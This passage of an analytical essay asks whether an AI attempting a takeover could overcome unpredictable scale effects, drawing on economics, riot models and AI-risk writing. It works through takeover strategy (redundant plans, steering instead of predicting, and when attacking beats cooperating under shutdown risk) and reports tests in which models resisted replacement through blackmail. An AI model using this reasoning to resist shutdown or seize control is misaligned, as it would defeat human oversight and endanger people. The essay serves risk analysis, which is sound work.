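Kokotajlo may simply have picked winners. In a comment on Xu and Shulman's post, he calls the three conquests "something like a natural experiment", arguing that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation are too many to be luck. He had predicted from the first two cases that he would find a third, and he did. But someone looking for failures could have found those too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States and died there in 1542 without conquering it. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. These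 failures don't explain away the successes, but anyone estimating the odds of a conquest needs to count both.

The conquests of Mexico and Peru are also odd precedents for dividing a large action into small ones. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage, a small action that had an enormous effect because so much depended on one man. Their plans still weren't reliable. In 1520 Cortés had to fight his way out of the Aztec capital at night with heavy losses, and Kokotajlo writes that the conquerors learned important details as they went along. He thinks Pizarro had presumably learned from Cortés, whose strategy was similar. Pizarro could therefore copy an entire conquest, but an AI attempting the first takeover would have precedents only for the individual steps.

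## Whether scale effects can be predicted before they are met

An AI that has precedents only for the separate steps must predict their combined effect at full scale. Engineers make a similar prediction when they estimate an aircraft's drag from a model in a wind tunnel. Predicting people is harder because they change their behaviour when they notice that their situation has changed. Economists have argued over this problem for half a century, and some have measured it by comparing small programmes with large ones.

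### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists who advised governments predicted the effects of new policies from records of how households and firms had responded to prices, incomes and taxes. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that people respond according to what they expect to happen, so a policy that changes their expectations also changes their responses. A pattern that has held for decades under one policy can therefore fail under another.

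The forecasters described the economy by an equation of the form

next year's y = F(y, x, θ, ε),

where y is the state of the economy, x is the government's policy, ε stands for chance events, and θ is a set of numbers that describe how people behave. They estimated θ from past data and kept it fixed while they tried out different policies. Lucas argued that θ depends on the rule by which the government chooses x, so a forecaster can't change the rule and keep the old θ.

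The error can be large, as in Lucas's example of a tax credit for firms that buy machines. At the rates he uses, a machine loses 15 percent of its value in a year, and a firm pays 14 percent a year for its capital. Owning a $100 machine for a year therefore costs the firm $114 − $85 = $29. If the government offers a 10 percent credit and firms think it is permanent, the machine costs them $90, but a year-old machine also sells for 10 percent less, because its buyer could get the credit on a new one. The yearly cost is $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If firms know that the credit will end within the year, the old machine keeps its price. The yearly cost is then $102.60 − $85 = $17.60, a saving of $11.40, so firms have a much stronger reason to buy now.

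Economists had been forecasting the effect of such credits as if firms always thought them permanent. Lucas works out a case in which the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one. Switching it on raises the amount of machinery firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the usual forecast, and in an extreme case by about seven times as much.

Lucas could calculate these errors because he had specified what the firms expected. His critique therefore shows that a forecaster needs a model of why people act as well as a record of what they did, but it doesn't prove that people are unpredictable. He thought economists could make good forecasts for policies that follow a stable rule known to everyone, but not for one-off, novel policies or policies that work by fooling people. He concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond must be open with them about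 policy.

An AI attempting a takeover can hardly announce its plan. While the plan stays secret, people behave as they did before, and estimates based on their past behaviour still work. But Lucas expected people to learn of an unannounced policy only gradually, and to change their behaviour in ways that forecasters could not predict from past data. So secrecy may preserve a familiar pattern of behaviour for a while but make it harder to predict how that pattern will break down.

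Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. Lucas himself granted that it seldom matters for forecasts a few months ahead.

### Three programmes at a larger size

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 per student increase in the United States' college tuition subsidy, using a model of the American economy of the mid-1980s. In the model, college attendance rises by 5.3 percent if wages stay as they are. But with more graduates looking for work, their wages fall relative to everyone else's, and college becomes less worthwhile. Once wages adjust, attendance rises by only 0.46 percent.

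A simplified version shows where the factor of ten comes from. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in attendance lowers graduates' wages enough to put off f percent of students. The final rise, x, must then satisfy

x = 5.3 − f × x, so x = 5.3 ÷ (1 + f),

and f has to be about 10.5 to give 0.46. An experiment with a few hundred students would leave wages where they were and give no information about f. Heckman and his colleagues could still estimate the effect without a national trial, because records of American wages and schooling contain evidence on what happens when graduates become more or less common.

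If students anticipate the fall in wages, the effect on attendance is small from the beginning. If they look only at current wages, the short-run effect is much closer to the 5.3 percent, and a government that judged the policy by its first few years could believe that the small-scale rule still held. Few people would guess that, in the simulation, a $5,000 subsidy also keeps about 0.3 percent of people out of college who would otherwise have gone, while bringing in about 2.5 percent who would not have.

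Other economists have since built richer models in which adjustments in wages and other factors make the long-run effect three to four times smaller, rather than ten times smaller. Economists can use theory to predict the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) examines a programme that grew during the study. Kenya wanted to hire primary school teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service. Trials in several countries had found that such teachers improve learning at low cost, partly because they must perform well to keep their jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 192 schools to three groups of 64. One group received a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision, another received one managed by the government on identical terms, and the third received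 none. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools. In the government's schools, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

Both groups had 64 schools, so the number of schools can't explain the difference, but the scale of the government's hiring outside the trial may have contributed to it. Four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union, which had little reason to fight over a few dozen posts, demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all teachers the government hired. Teachers in the government's part of the trial may have concluded that they would keep their jobs however little their pupils learned. They also waited longer for their salaries. Bold and colleagues present this explanation as tentative, and some of the gap may reflect a less capable administration.

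Cash transfers turned out better than many people would have expected. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages in western Kenya. In the year when payments peaked, the money amounted to over 15 percent of the treated villages' annual output. The square-root law and the compute market both suggest that so much extra buying would push up prices and leave people who received nothing worse off.

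To find out, the researchers varied how much money reached each neighbourhood. They randomly assigned groups of villages so that two-thirds of the villages received transfers in some groups and one-third in others. Households that received nothing were spending 13 percent more a year and a half after the transfers began, largely because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when the transfers were largest. Each dollar of transfers raised the area's total income by about $2.50.

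An earlier simulation of cash transfers in rural Kenya had put that last figure between $1.60 and $1.90, so economists had foreseen that the money would benefit other people too, but underestimated how much. They explained the low inflation mostly afterwards. In *Slack and Economic Development* (2024), Walker, Shah and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first one, point to idle capacity. A village needs an entire grain mill even if it has too little grain to keep the mill busy. When customers have more money, the miller grinds more without needing to raise his price. The team's model gives $1.50 per dollar transferred, which is within the margin of error of the measured $2.50.

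The same model implies that larger transfers, or transfers to busy cities, would bring somewhat less extra income per dollar, because mills and shops eventually reach capacity and raise prices. The experiment can't show whether this is right, because the transfers came to less than 0.1 percent of Kenya's total output. Goods and labour from elsewhere could help meet the extra demand in one rural area, but they would be harder to find if every village received the money at once.

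Someone who extrapolated from small trials would have overestimated the benefits of the tuition subsidy and the contract teachers, and underestimated those of the cash if the trials had measured only the people who received it. Because the errors run in both directions, a planner can't correct for scale by adding a safety margin on one side. But economists foresaw the wage effect of the subsidy, and Bold and colleagues suspected before they began that politics and weak administration might undo the teachers' incentives. Nobody knew beforehand how strong these effects would be.

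### When small results were never true

Some apparent effects of scale arise from which studies get published. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter about a benefit. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to scale*, compared published academic trials of nudges with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two large American organisations that run them for governments. The academic nudges increased the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government ones by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of this gap, which looks like an effect of scale, to journals' tendency to publish trials that found large effects.

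Experts did not correct for this very well. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) used the same government trials to compare the forecasts of 237 behavioural scientists with a rule that every nudge has no effect, and the rule was at least as accurate. An AI that learned from published successes would start with the same bias, though it could learn to correct for it, as DellaVigna and Linos did.

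### Forecasts that people hear about

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani found that a correct public forecast of the economy can exist even though people react to it. Herbert Simon found the same for election forecasts that year.

Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to help whoever is behind, so each percentage point above 50 in the forecast costs her half a point. If a newspaper predicts 60 percent, she gets 55, and the newspaper is wrong. The correct forecast F has to satisfy

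F = 60 − 0.5 × (F − 50),

which gives 56.7 percent. If the newspaper predicts that figure, voters react to it and make it true.

A graph can show the general argument. It plots the candidate's share of the vote against her forecast share, both from 0 to 100 percent, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve of results starts on or above the diagonal, because she can't get less than 0 percent, and ends on or below it, because she can't get more than 100. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at some point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, and the forecast there comes true.

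Institutions often respond in jumps, though, because a rule either applies or it doesn't. Suppose a government will ban further server purchases for the year if the official forecast of purchases reaches 10 million. Firms will buy 12 million servers without the ban and 3 million with it. Any forecast the government publishes will be wrong, because a forecast of 10 million or more triggers the ban and limits purchases to 3 million, while a lower one lets firms buy 12 million.

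Even without jumps, a correct forecast may exist that nobody can find. In the simplified version of the tuition example, if students believed a forecast that attendance would rise by F percent, it would rise by 5.3 − 10.5 × F percent. A forecast of 0.46 percent would come true, but a forecast of 0.56 percent would put off so many students that attendance would fall by about 0.6 percent. When people respond this strongly, a forecast that is a tenth of a point away from the correct one misses the outcome by more than ten times that amount, and repeatedly publishing corrected forecasts makes the errors grow.

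An AI planning a takeover would keep its forecasts to itself, which avoids this problem. But its opponents would be making forecasts too, and would want the AI's to be wrong. Suppose an intruder can try one of two doors and a guard can watch only one. A clever intruder will discover any habit the guard has, but if the guard chooses by coin toss each night, even the cleverest intruder gets in only half the time. His chance of getting past ten such guards in a row is less than one in a thousand.

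### One person in a hundred

A correct forecast can also depend on a detail that nobody would think to measure. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, two rioters are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

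If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks his window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so he remains alone. The crowd's average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would probably describe the first event as the work of radicals and the second as one disturbed man among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

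This crowd has fixed points too. Let N(r) be the number of people willing to riot when they believe that r people are rioting. In the original crowd, N(r) is r + 1 until everybody has joined, so the only forecast that comes true is 100. In the changed crowd, N(1) = 1 and N(100) = 100, so forecasts of 1 and 100 would both come true. If everyone believed a radio report that the whole square was rioting, they would all riot, but only one person would if they believed a report of one vandal. So a forecaster who knew every threshold would still need to know which report people had heard.

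Usually a forecaster knows much less than that. Suppose he knows only that thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a city, and 100 of its people happen to gather. The chance that nobody has a threshold of 0, so that nothing happens, is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, by the same calculation as in the power station example. The chance that all 100 riot is 101^99 ÷ 100^100, or a little under 3 percent. In the other 60 percent or so of cases, a riot starts but stops before everyone joins. So even with perfect statistics about the city, he can predict very little about what this particular crowd will do.

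Most crowds are less sensitive to one person's threshold. If nobody has a threshold below 10, no riot will start, and a forecaster can be confident of that without knowing anyone's exact threshold. If ten people have a threshold of 0 and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90, all 100 riot, even if one of them changes from 1 to 2. The hard part may be telling which kind of crowd one is dealing with, because people often hide what they would be willing to do. In 1991 the economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe had surprised nearly everyone, including many dissidents.

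### What greater intelligence adds

A more intelligent planner could predict many scale effects better. For example, the low inflation in Kenya was probably predictable from facts available before anyone sent money. The average business outside farming served 1.9 customers an hour, so its owner had plenty of time to serve more. But someone had to see that this mattered and work out how much. An AI might quickly build models of such effects, and could test thousands of them against old data before choosing one.

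An AI could also collect more data. The AI copies Karnofsky describes could question every shopkeeper in a district, or study how firms in fifty countries responded to tax credits. This would help most where many similar cases exist, as with graduates' wages.

An AI could also correct its mistakes faster. Lucas describes economic forecasters doing something similar. When their models have been wrong in the same direction for several months, they adjust them by the average error, and their short-term forecasts improve. But he warns that this kind of success is little evidence that forecasts of the distant future will be accurate. If the behaviour being forecast drifts like a random walk, the typical error from this drift is ten times as large for 100 weeks ahead as for next week, however well the forecaster has tracked it so far. Quick correction makes a long plan safer if the AI can change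 course after each step, but helps much less if one of the steps is irreversible.

Better measurement helps even less when reactions amplify small errors. If an error doubles with each round of reaction, a planner with measurements a thousand times as accurate can predict about ten more rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. Predicting another ten rounds would require another thousandfold improvement.

### What it can't supply

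An AI would have to ask, eavesdrop or look at what a person has done before to learn their threshold for joining a crowd, because thinking harder about the crowd wouldn't reveal it. An AI with access to many people's messages might learn a great deal about such private facts. But some facts have never been recorded, such as the output of the small rooftop solar systems that dropped out before the Iberian blackout.

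Some responses can't be discovered in advance because the people responsible haven't decided on them yet. In the summer of 1979, the Hunts could not have learned what limit the New York exchange's governors would later set on silver contracts, even with complete access to the exchange's files. An AI could estimate the chance of each possible decision, but that helps little if its plan fails when one particular vote goes against it.

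An AI also can't run a full-size trial of a takeover to see how governments respond, because the trial itself would provoke the response. Kenya's government could have waited for its pilot to finish before hiring its 18,000 teachers, though it didn't. An AI can run simulations, but a simulated government reacts only in ways that follow from what the AI already believes about governments. The best substitute is to watch what happens when others act on a large scale. Such cases are rare, and as with OpenAI's memory agreements, it is often hard to tell which effects the large actor caused.

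### Steering instead of predicting

A large actor can sometimes bring about a result that it would otherwise have to predict. In 2022 Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a way to measure this ability, which they call performative power. They had online platforms in mind. For each action f open to a firm, such as reordering its search results, compare what every user u does now, z(u), with what the same user would do after the action, z_f(u). Performative power is the largest average difference that the firm can cause:

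P = the maximum over f of the average over u of the distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

If a video site could change people's daily viewing by 4 minutes on average with a new layout and by 12 minutes with a new way of recommending videos, its performative power is 12 minutes.

Hardt and his colleagues prove that a firm with almost no performative power, like a price taker, gains very little from trying to steer its users, while a firm with a lot of performative power may earn more by changing what users do than by predicting it accurately. Similarly, an AI that could send ten people of its own into Granovetter's square to start the riot would not need to know whether one person's threshold was 1 or 2.

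In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank similarly began controlling an exchange rate instead of predicting it. It promised to buy foreign currency without limit to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. For more than three years it did not need to forecast how low the euro would go, because its own purchases held the rate up, but the amount it had to buy depended on what everyone else did. In January 2015 it abandoned the promise, and the euro lost more than a tenth of its value in francs within a day.

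Steering people still requires some prediction. Performative power measures how much an actor can change people's behaviour, not how accurately it can produce a particular change. An attacker who blacks out a country has a lot of performative power but may have little control over what follows. People also adapt once they recognise that someone is steering them, as website owners do when they rewrite their pages to suit a search engine. Predictions based on their past behaviour then become unreliable, which is the problem Lucas described.

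To steer events, an AI also needs influence over many people. A search company can steer by reordering its results because billions of people already use them, and an AI whose advice most officials and companies followed would be in a similar position. An AI hiding on rented servers can influence few people before it has grown, so it would have to rely on prediction during the stage when it is easiest to shut down.

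## The argument from scale, premise by premise

A small AI hiding on rented servers does not look like a promising conqueror. Behind this impression is an argument with four premises:

1. To take over, an AI has to act on a far larger scale than it has ever tried.
2. At that scale, the effects of its actions change.
3. The AI can't predict these changes well enough.
4. Its mistakes will expose or defeat it.

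If all of this is true, a takeover attempt would probably fail, and an AI careful enough to realise this would not make one.

### Does a takeover need so much size?

People could hand over control lawfully, a little at a time. Suppose an AI runs ports for their owners and its business grows by 20 percent a month. After two years it runs about 80 times as much as at the start, but it has never had to work at more than 1.2 times the scale it already knew. It hasn't practised keeping a port whose owner wants it back, though it may not need to if no owner ever asks.

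People could also lose control without any single AI acting on a large scale. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes situations in which one AI, or several working together, could disempower humanity from situations in which many AIs could do it without coordinating, because each grabs some power at around the same time. In an uncoordinated takeover, each AI might seize no more than a company or a server farm. None has to predict the combined effect, because none is planning it. Carlsmith thinks people have a better chance if the power grabs are months apart, since they can deal with one before the next begins.

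New technology might make large purchases and mass recruitment unnecessary. An AI with a sufficiently deadly weapon might need only a laboratory and a few helpers. Michael Vermeer of RAND, who wrote the paper on last resorts against a rogue AI, also led a study of whether AI could kill every human. He describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team assumed the AI would try, and examined three methods.

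Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by getting people to produce a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, which is less than the mass of plastic made each year but still a large amount. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. The AI would have to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society had collapsed.

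So even an AI with advanced technology might have to work on a huge scale to kill everyone. But extinction is a much stricter standard than takeover. If 800,000 scattered people survived, humanity would not be extinct, but they could hardly take back control from an AI that held the factories and power stations. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI in control would be in "no hurry", since it would have billions of years to do whatever it wanted. If so, it could delay its largest actions until nobody could respond to them. The RAND study therefore doesn't show that a takeover needs the same scale as extinction, though most takeovers would also require help, secrecy and control of physical systems.

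An AI that relies on new technology also gives up the track record that familiar actions have. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who is sceptical of AI doom, expects any plan for world domination to include steps that nobody can calculate in advance. The AI would have to experiment, which takes time and might give it away. Using new technology would avoid the problem of scale, but its novelty could be a worse problem.

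### When size helps

The evidence that effects change with scale is strong, but the argument works only if the changes hurt the AI on balance, and some of them wouldn't. For example, the cash transfers in Kenya did more good than economists had predicted, and the Hunts owed so much that banks lent the family more.

Other AIs could either oppose a takeover attempt or join it. titotal expects AIs with different goals to gang up on whichever one is close to winning, as players do in many board games. Carlsmith describes the opposite possibility, that AIs will join a rebellion once they see it begin, hoping to share the spoils. States have both opposed rising powers and sided with them. If each AI's decision depends on how many others have already joined, one or two AIs might determine the outcome, as in Granovetter's crowd. That makes the outcome hard to predict, but not necessarily bad for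 the AI that started the rebellion.

### A plan can survive bad forecasts

titotal argues that intelligence can't make up for missing information. For example, no AI, however intelligent, could guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of his chats. He is right about the password, but a thief who can't guess it can trick the owner into revealing it, or look for another account with a weaker password. The thief needs only one method to work, and he doesn't have to know beforehand which it will be.

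*What would a concrete AI takeover plan look like?*, a post on an online forum, similarly observes that human chess players tend to choose a couple of attacks and stick to them, whereas chess programs switch plans constantly. An AI that worked like this would only have to keep enough options open to cope with whatever a government decided next year, without having to forecast the decision. For many purposes, this robustness is a good substitute for prediction.

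A robust plan is also expensive. In the earlier example, buying 40 percent of a fixed supply of compute raised the price to a little under three times its old level or nearly eight times, depending on how readily other customers cut back. If the AI doesn't know which to expect, a robust plan has to budget for the higher price. An AI that already runs a large business may have that much to spare, but one running on stolen servers does not. A chess program can also see the whole board, while an AI might not learn about a change in the rules until a bank has frozen its accounts.

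The claim that an AI can't predict scale effects well enough is therefore most convincing for a small AI with few options. An AI that already has money, allies and a secure place to run may not need to predict them very accurately.

### Ten steps at 95 percent

Suppose a takeover plan has ten necessary steps and each has a 95 percent chance of working. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten work is

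0.95^10 = 60 percent.

If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan's chance drops to 35 percent, and at 80 percent per step it drops to 11 percent. An AI that overestimates its chance at each step by only five percentage points can therefore overestimate the whole plan's chance by 25 points.

Now give the AI a second, independent way to carry out each step, also with a 95 percent chance of working. A step then fails only if both ways fail, and the plan's chance of success is

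(1 − 0.05²)^10 = 97.5 percent.

This assumes that the AI can try again after any failed first try. If half of those failures lead investigators to the AI and end the plan, each step has a 97.4 percent chance of working and the whole plan has a 77 percent chance.

Failures can also share a cause, such as an emergency law that blocks every method at once. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that something blocks every method, and that otherwise each method fails independently, just often enough that its overall chance of success is 95 percent. The table compares this with the two extremes.

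| Source of failures | One way to do each step | Two ways to do each step |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 60 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Mostly one shared cause | 86 percent | 96 percent |
| Only one shared cause | 95 percent | 95 percent |

A shared cause of failure helps a plan that has only one way to do each step, because the steps fail together, which leaves more occasions when they all work. But it also limits how much adding alternatives can help. If there is a 4 percent chance that everything fails, the plan's chance of success can't exceed 96 percent, even with a hundred ways to do each step.

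An AI could also run several complete plans at once. Someone in the discussion of the chess observation imagines it infiltrating many groups in a country and promoting the ones where it makes progress. It might phone and befriend each of the rival candidates to lead a group, without revealing its identity. Five independent plans with a 20 percent chance each would give a 67 percent chance that at least one works. But the plans would not be independent if two of the candidates compared notes, or if investigators who found one plan then looked for others, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

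This arithmetic shows that an AI can make many mistakes and still succeed if it has alternatives and no single mistake ruins them all. The 95 percent is invented, so the results are not estimates of how likely a takeover is.

Exposure doesn't always mean defeat, either. About six weeks after tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, OpenAI began releasing a more capable model. Governments would probably respond more harshly to a takeover attempt, but they would be acting in conditions they had never faced. No government has dealt with an AI that controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies, as the AI did in RAND's cyberattack exercise. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure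 from the start, which suggests that they have yet to prepare.

Inexperience hurts both sides, but not equally at every stage. While the AI is small, its opponents can recover from many mistakes because they own the power stations and can try again. Once the AI has many copies and powerful allies, it can recover from mistakes too, and its opponents' mistakes become more dangerous.

### One try for each side

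People who work on AI alignment often say that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try". In Carlsmith's version, that try comes when an AI could take over if it chose to. From then on, human safety depends on the AI's goals, which nobody has been able to test under those conditions because earlier AIs could not have taken over.

He points out that a critical try is not always frightening. That depends on how likely failure is and how much one can learn in conditions where failure isn't fatal. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt because they had learned enough from safer work beforehand.

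An AI can't rehearse how governments would respond to a takeover attempt. Engineers can face a similar limit. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky imagines them testing the Mars Observer probe on Earth, in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber. These tests still couldn't have reproduced eleven months of leaking vapour in zero gravity. Experience can even make predictions worse. According to Yudkowsky, the First World War left French generals with confident but false beliefs about the next war, and they ignored some war games that suggested the Germans might come through the Ardennes. An AI that had deceived thousands of people one at a time could become overconfident in the same way.

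The parallel fails on timing, because an AI can choose when to act and may be able to wait until its chances improve, while people may not know that their critical try has begun. But people can run copies of an AI thousands of times in invented situations, including fake opportunities to escape, and change it if they dislike the result. The AI can't do this to a government, and it may be unable to tell a real opportunity from a fake one.

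People disagree about how much they can learn from such tests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town before giving him a country. He might behave well in the town only because the townspeople could still beat him up. One alignment researcher replied that AIs will move up gradually, as if from running a town to running a province, with real power at each stage. He doubts that they could hide bad intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. This argument is less reassuring about the AI that is best at hiding its intentions than about AIs in general.

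Failure also has different consequences for the two sides. A failed takeover may end one AI's chances, but somebody can build another AI. People can't recover from an irreversible takeover, so they have to stop every serious attempt, while AIs as a group need only one success. However, an AI that fails gains nothing from a later AI's success unless the two have similar goals.

### What a failed attempt changes

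titotal believes that failed attempts would make later ones much harder. After an attack by an AI, people would know its methods, watch other AIs more closely, and spend more on security and safety research. He notes that the September 11 attacks changed airport security for decades and that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power, although neither came anywhere near threatening humanity.

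He also expects the first attempts to come early, from AIs that misjudge their chances. In one of his simulations, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need. They actually need ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident AI attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years. A careless AI might therefore alert everybody while a more careful one is still waiting.

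He warns that these numbers are purely illustrative. The result depends heavily on the AIs making independent errors, and copies of one model would not. If nine-tenths of the variance in the 1,000 estimates came from errors shared by all the AIs, the first attack would come after about eight years on average instead of three and a half. A world with many copies of a few models may therefore get fewer early warnings than titotal expects.

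People might also wrongly conclude from a clumsy attack that AIs are harmless. titotal thinks this is unlikely if attacks continue and get stronger. The incidents of 2026 led to pauses, investigations and a voluntary accord, but not to a general halt. They may be too mild to count as the kind of warning he has in mind, since the agents were not trying to seize power.

The usual reply is that one AI's failure to destroy the world doesn't prove the world is safe, because people will keep building stronger AIs. In response, titotal argues that an AI's strength matters only relative to its opposition. If each new rogue AI faces a thousand equally powerful AIs that side with humans, making all of them stronger doesn't help the rogue.

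The disagreement is about which grows faster, the strength of hostile AIs or the precautions against them, and nobody has a good estimate of either rate. Suppose the first attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and each failure halves the next attempt's chance. Then the chance that at least one attempt succeeds never exceeds about 19 percent, however many there are. But if each new AI is just strong enough to offset the new precautions, every attempt has a 10 percent chance, and the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 88 percent.

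### Why an AI might not wait

PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, claims on its page *AI takeover* that takeover can happen only once, because the winner would stop all other AIs. It infers that a rational superintelligence would try as soon as it could. But that might mean trying at a 10 percent chance of success or waiting for 99 percent. An AI with no rivals and no fear of shutdown would lose little by waiting for better odds.

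titotal offers a simple model of how rivals change an AI's decision about when to attack. An AI's chance of final victory is P ÷ N, where P is its chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of AIs that would then fight for that victory. If P doubles every year while N grows by half, the AI's overall chance rises by a third each year, so it should wait until P stops rising. If P grows by half while N doubles, its chance falls by a quarter each year, so it should attack at once, even if P is only 1 percent. In this model, AIs that improve slowly have the most reason to attack early. The model assumes that every AI pursues a fixed goal no matter what, which titotal doesn't expect.

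Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies the threat of shutdown instead. His AI earns a reward r at each step and values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of its present value. As long as it cooperates with humans, they shut it down with probability p after each step. The value of cooperating is

r ÷ (1 − γ × (1 − p)),

and the value of taking over immediately, at a one-off cost C, is

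γ × r ÷ (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward, and taking over is worth 99 steps minus the reward lost in the takeover. So the AI prefers to take over if that loss is less than about 49 steps.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which leaves out everything that could go wrong because of scale. But a chance of failure is easy to add. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, failure leaves the AI with nothing, and C is zero, then taking over is worth q × 99 steps of reward. The AI prefers it once q is high enough.

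| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating, in steps of reward | Chance of success above which an attempt pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 91 | 92 percent |
| 1 percent | 50 | 51 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 percent |

An AI that expects to run for a long time would need to be nearly sure of success before attempting a takeover. One that will certainly be shut down after the current step would accept about a one in a hundred chance, because it has little to lose.

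Uncertainty alone doesn't change these figures. Suppose the AI can't predict how governments will react, and thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 1 percent or 39 percent, which averages to 20 percent. If it faces a 10 percent risk of shutdown at each step, it does better to try than to cooperate, although it would most likely fail. An AI with plenty of time would try to find out which figure was right before acting, but the longer this takes, the more likely someone is to shut it down first. An AI that especially dislikes gambling, or that regards a failed attempt as worse than an ordinary shutdown, would demand better odds.

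There is some evidence that current models may resist replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarizes tests by Lynch and colleagues, which Anthropic published in 2025. Models were given access to an invented company's emails, where they could learn that the company planned to replace them with an AI that had different goals. In many cases the model acted against the company, sometimes by attempting blackmail. The scenario was fictional, and blackmail is a much smaller action than takeover, so these tests don't show that a model would gamble on a takeover.

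An AI might also not mind being replaced, for instance if its successor has the same goals. If it does mind, it could try to bargain instead of fighting, and its developers could give it more to lose. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That might reassure an AI that wants to continue existing, but not one that wants a particular outcome and expects its successor to work against that outcome.

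Such an AI may have no chance of success if it waits. It could therefore prefer a small, poorly known chance to none, even if every premise of the argument from scale is true and its takeover attempt would probably fail.
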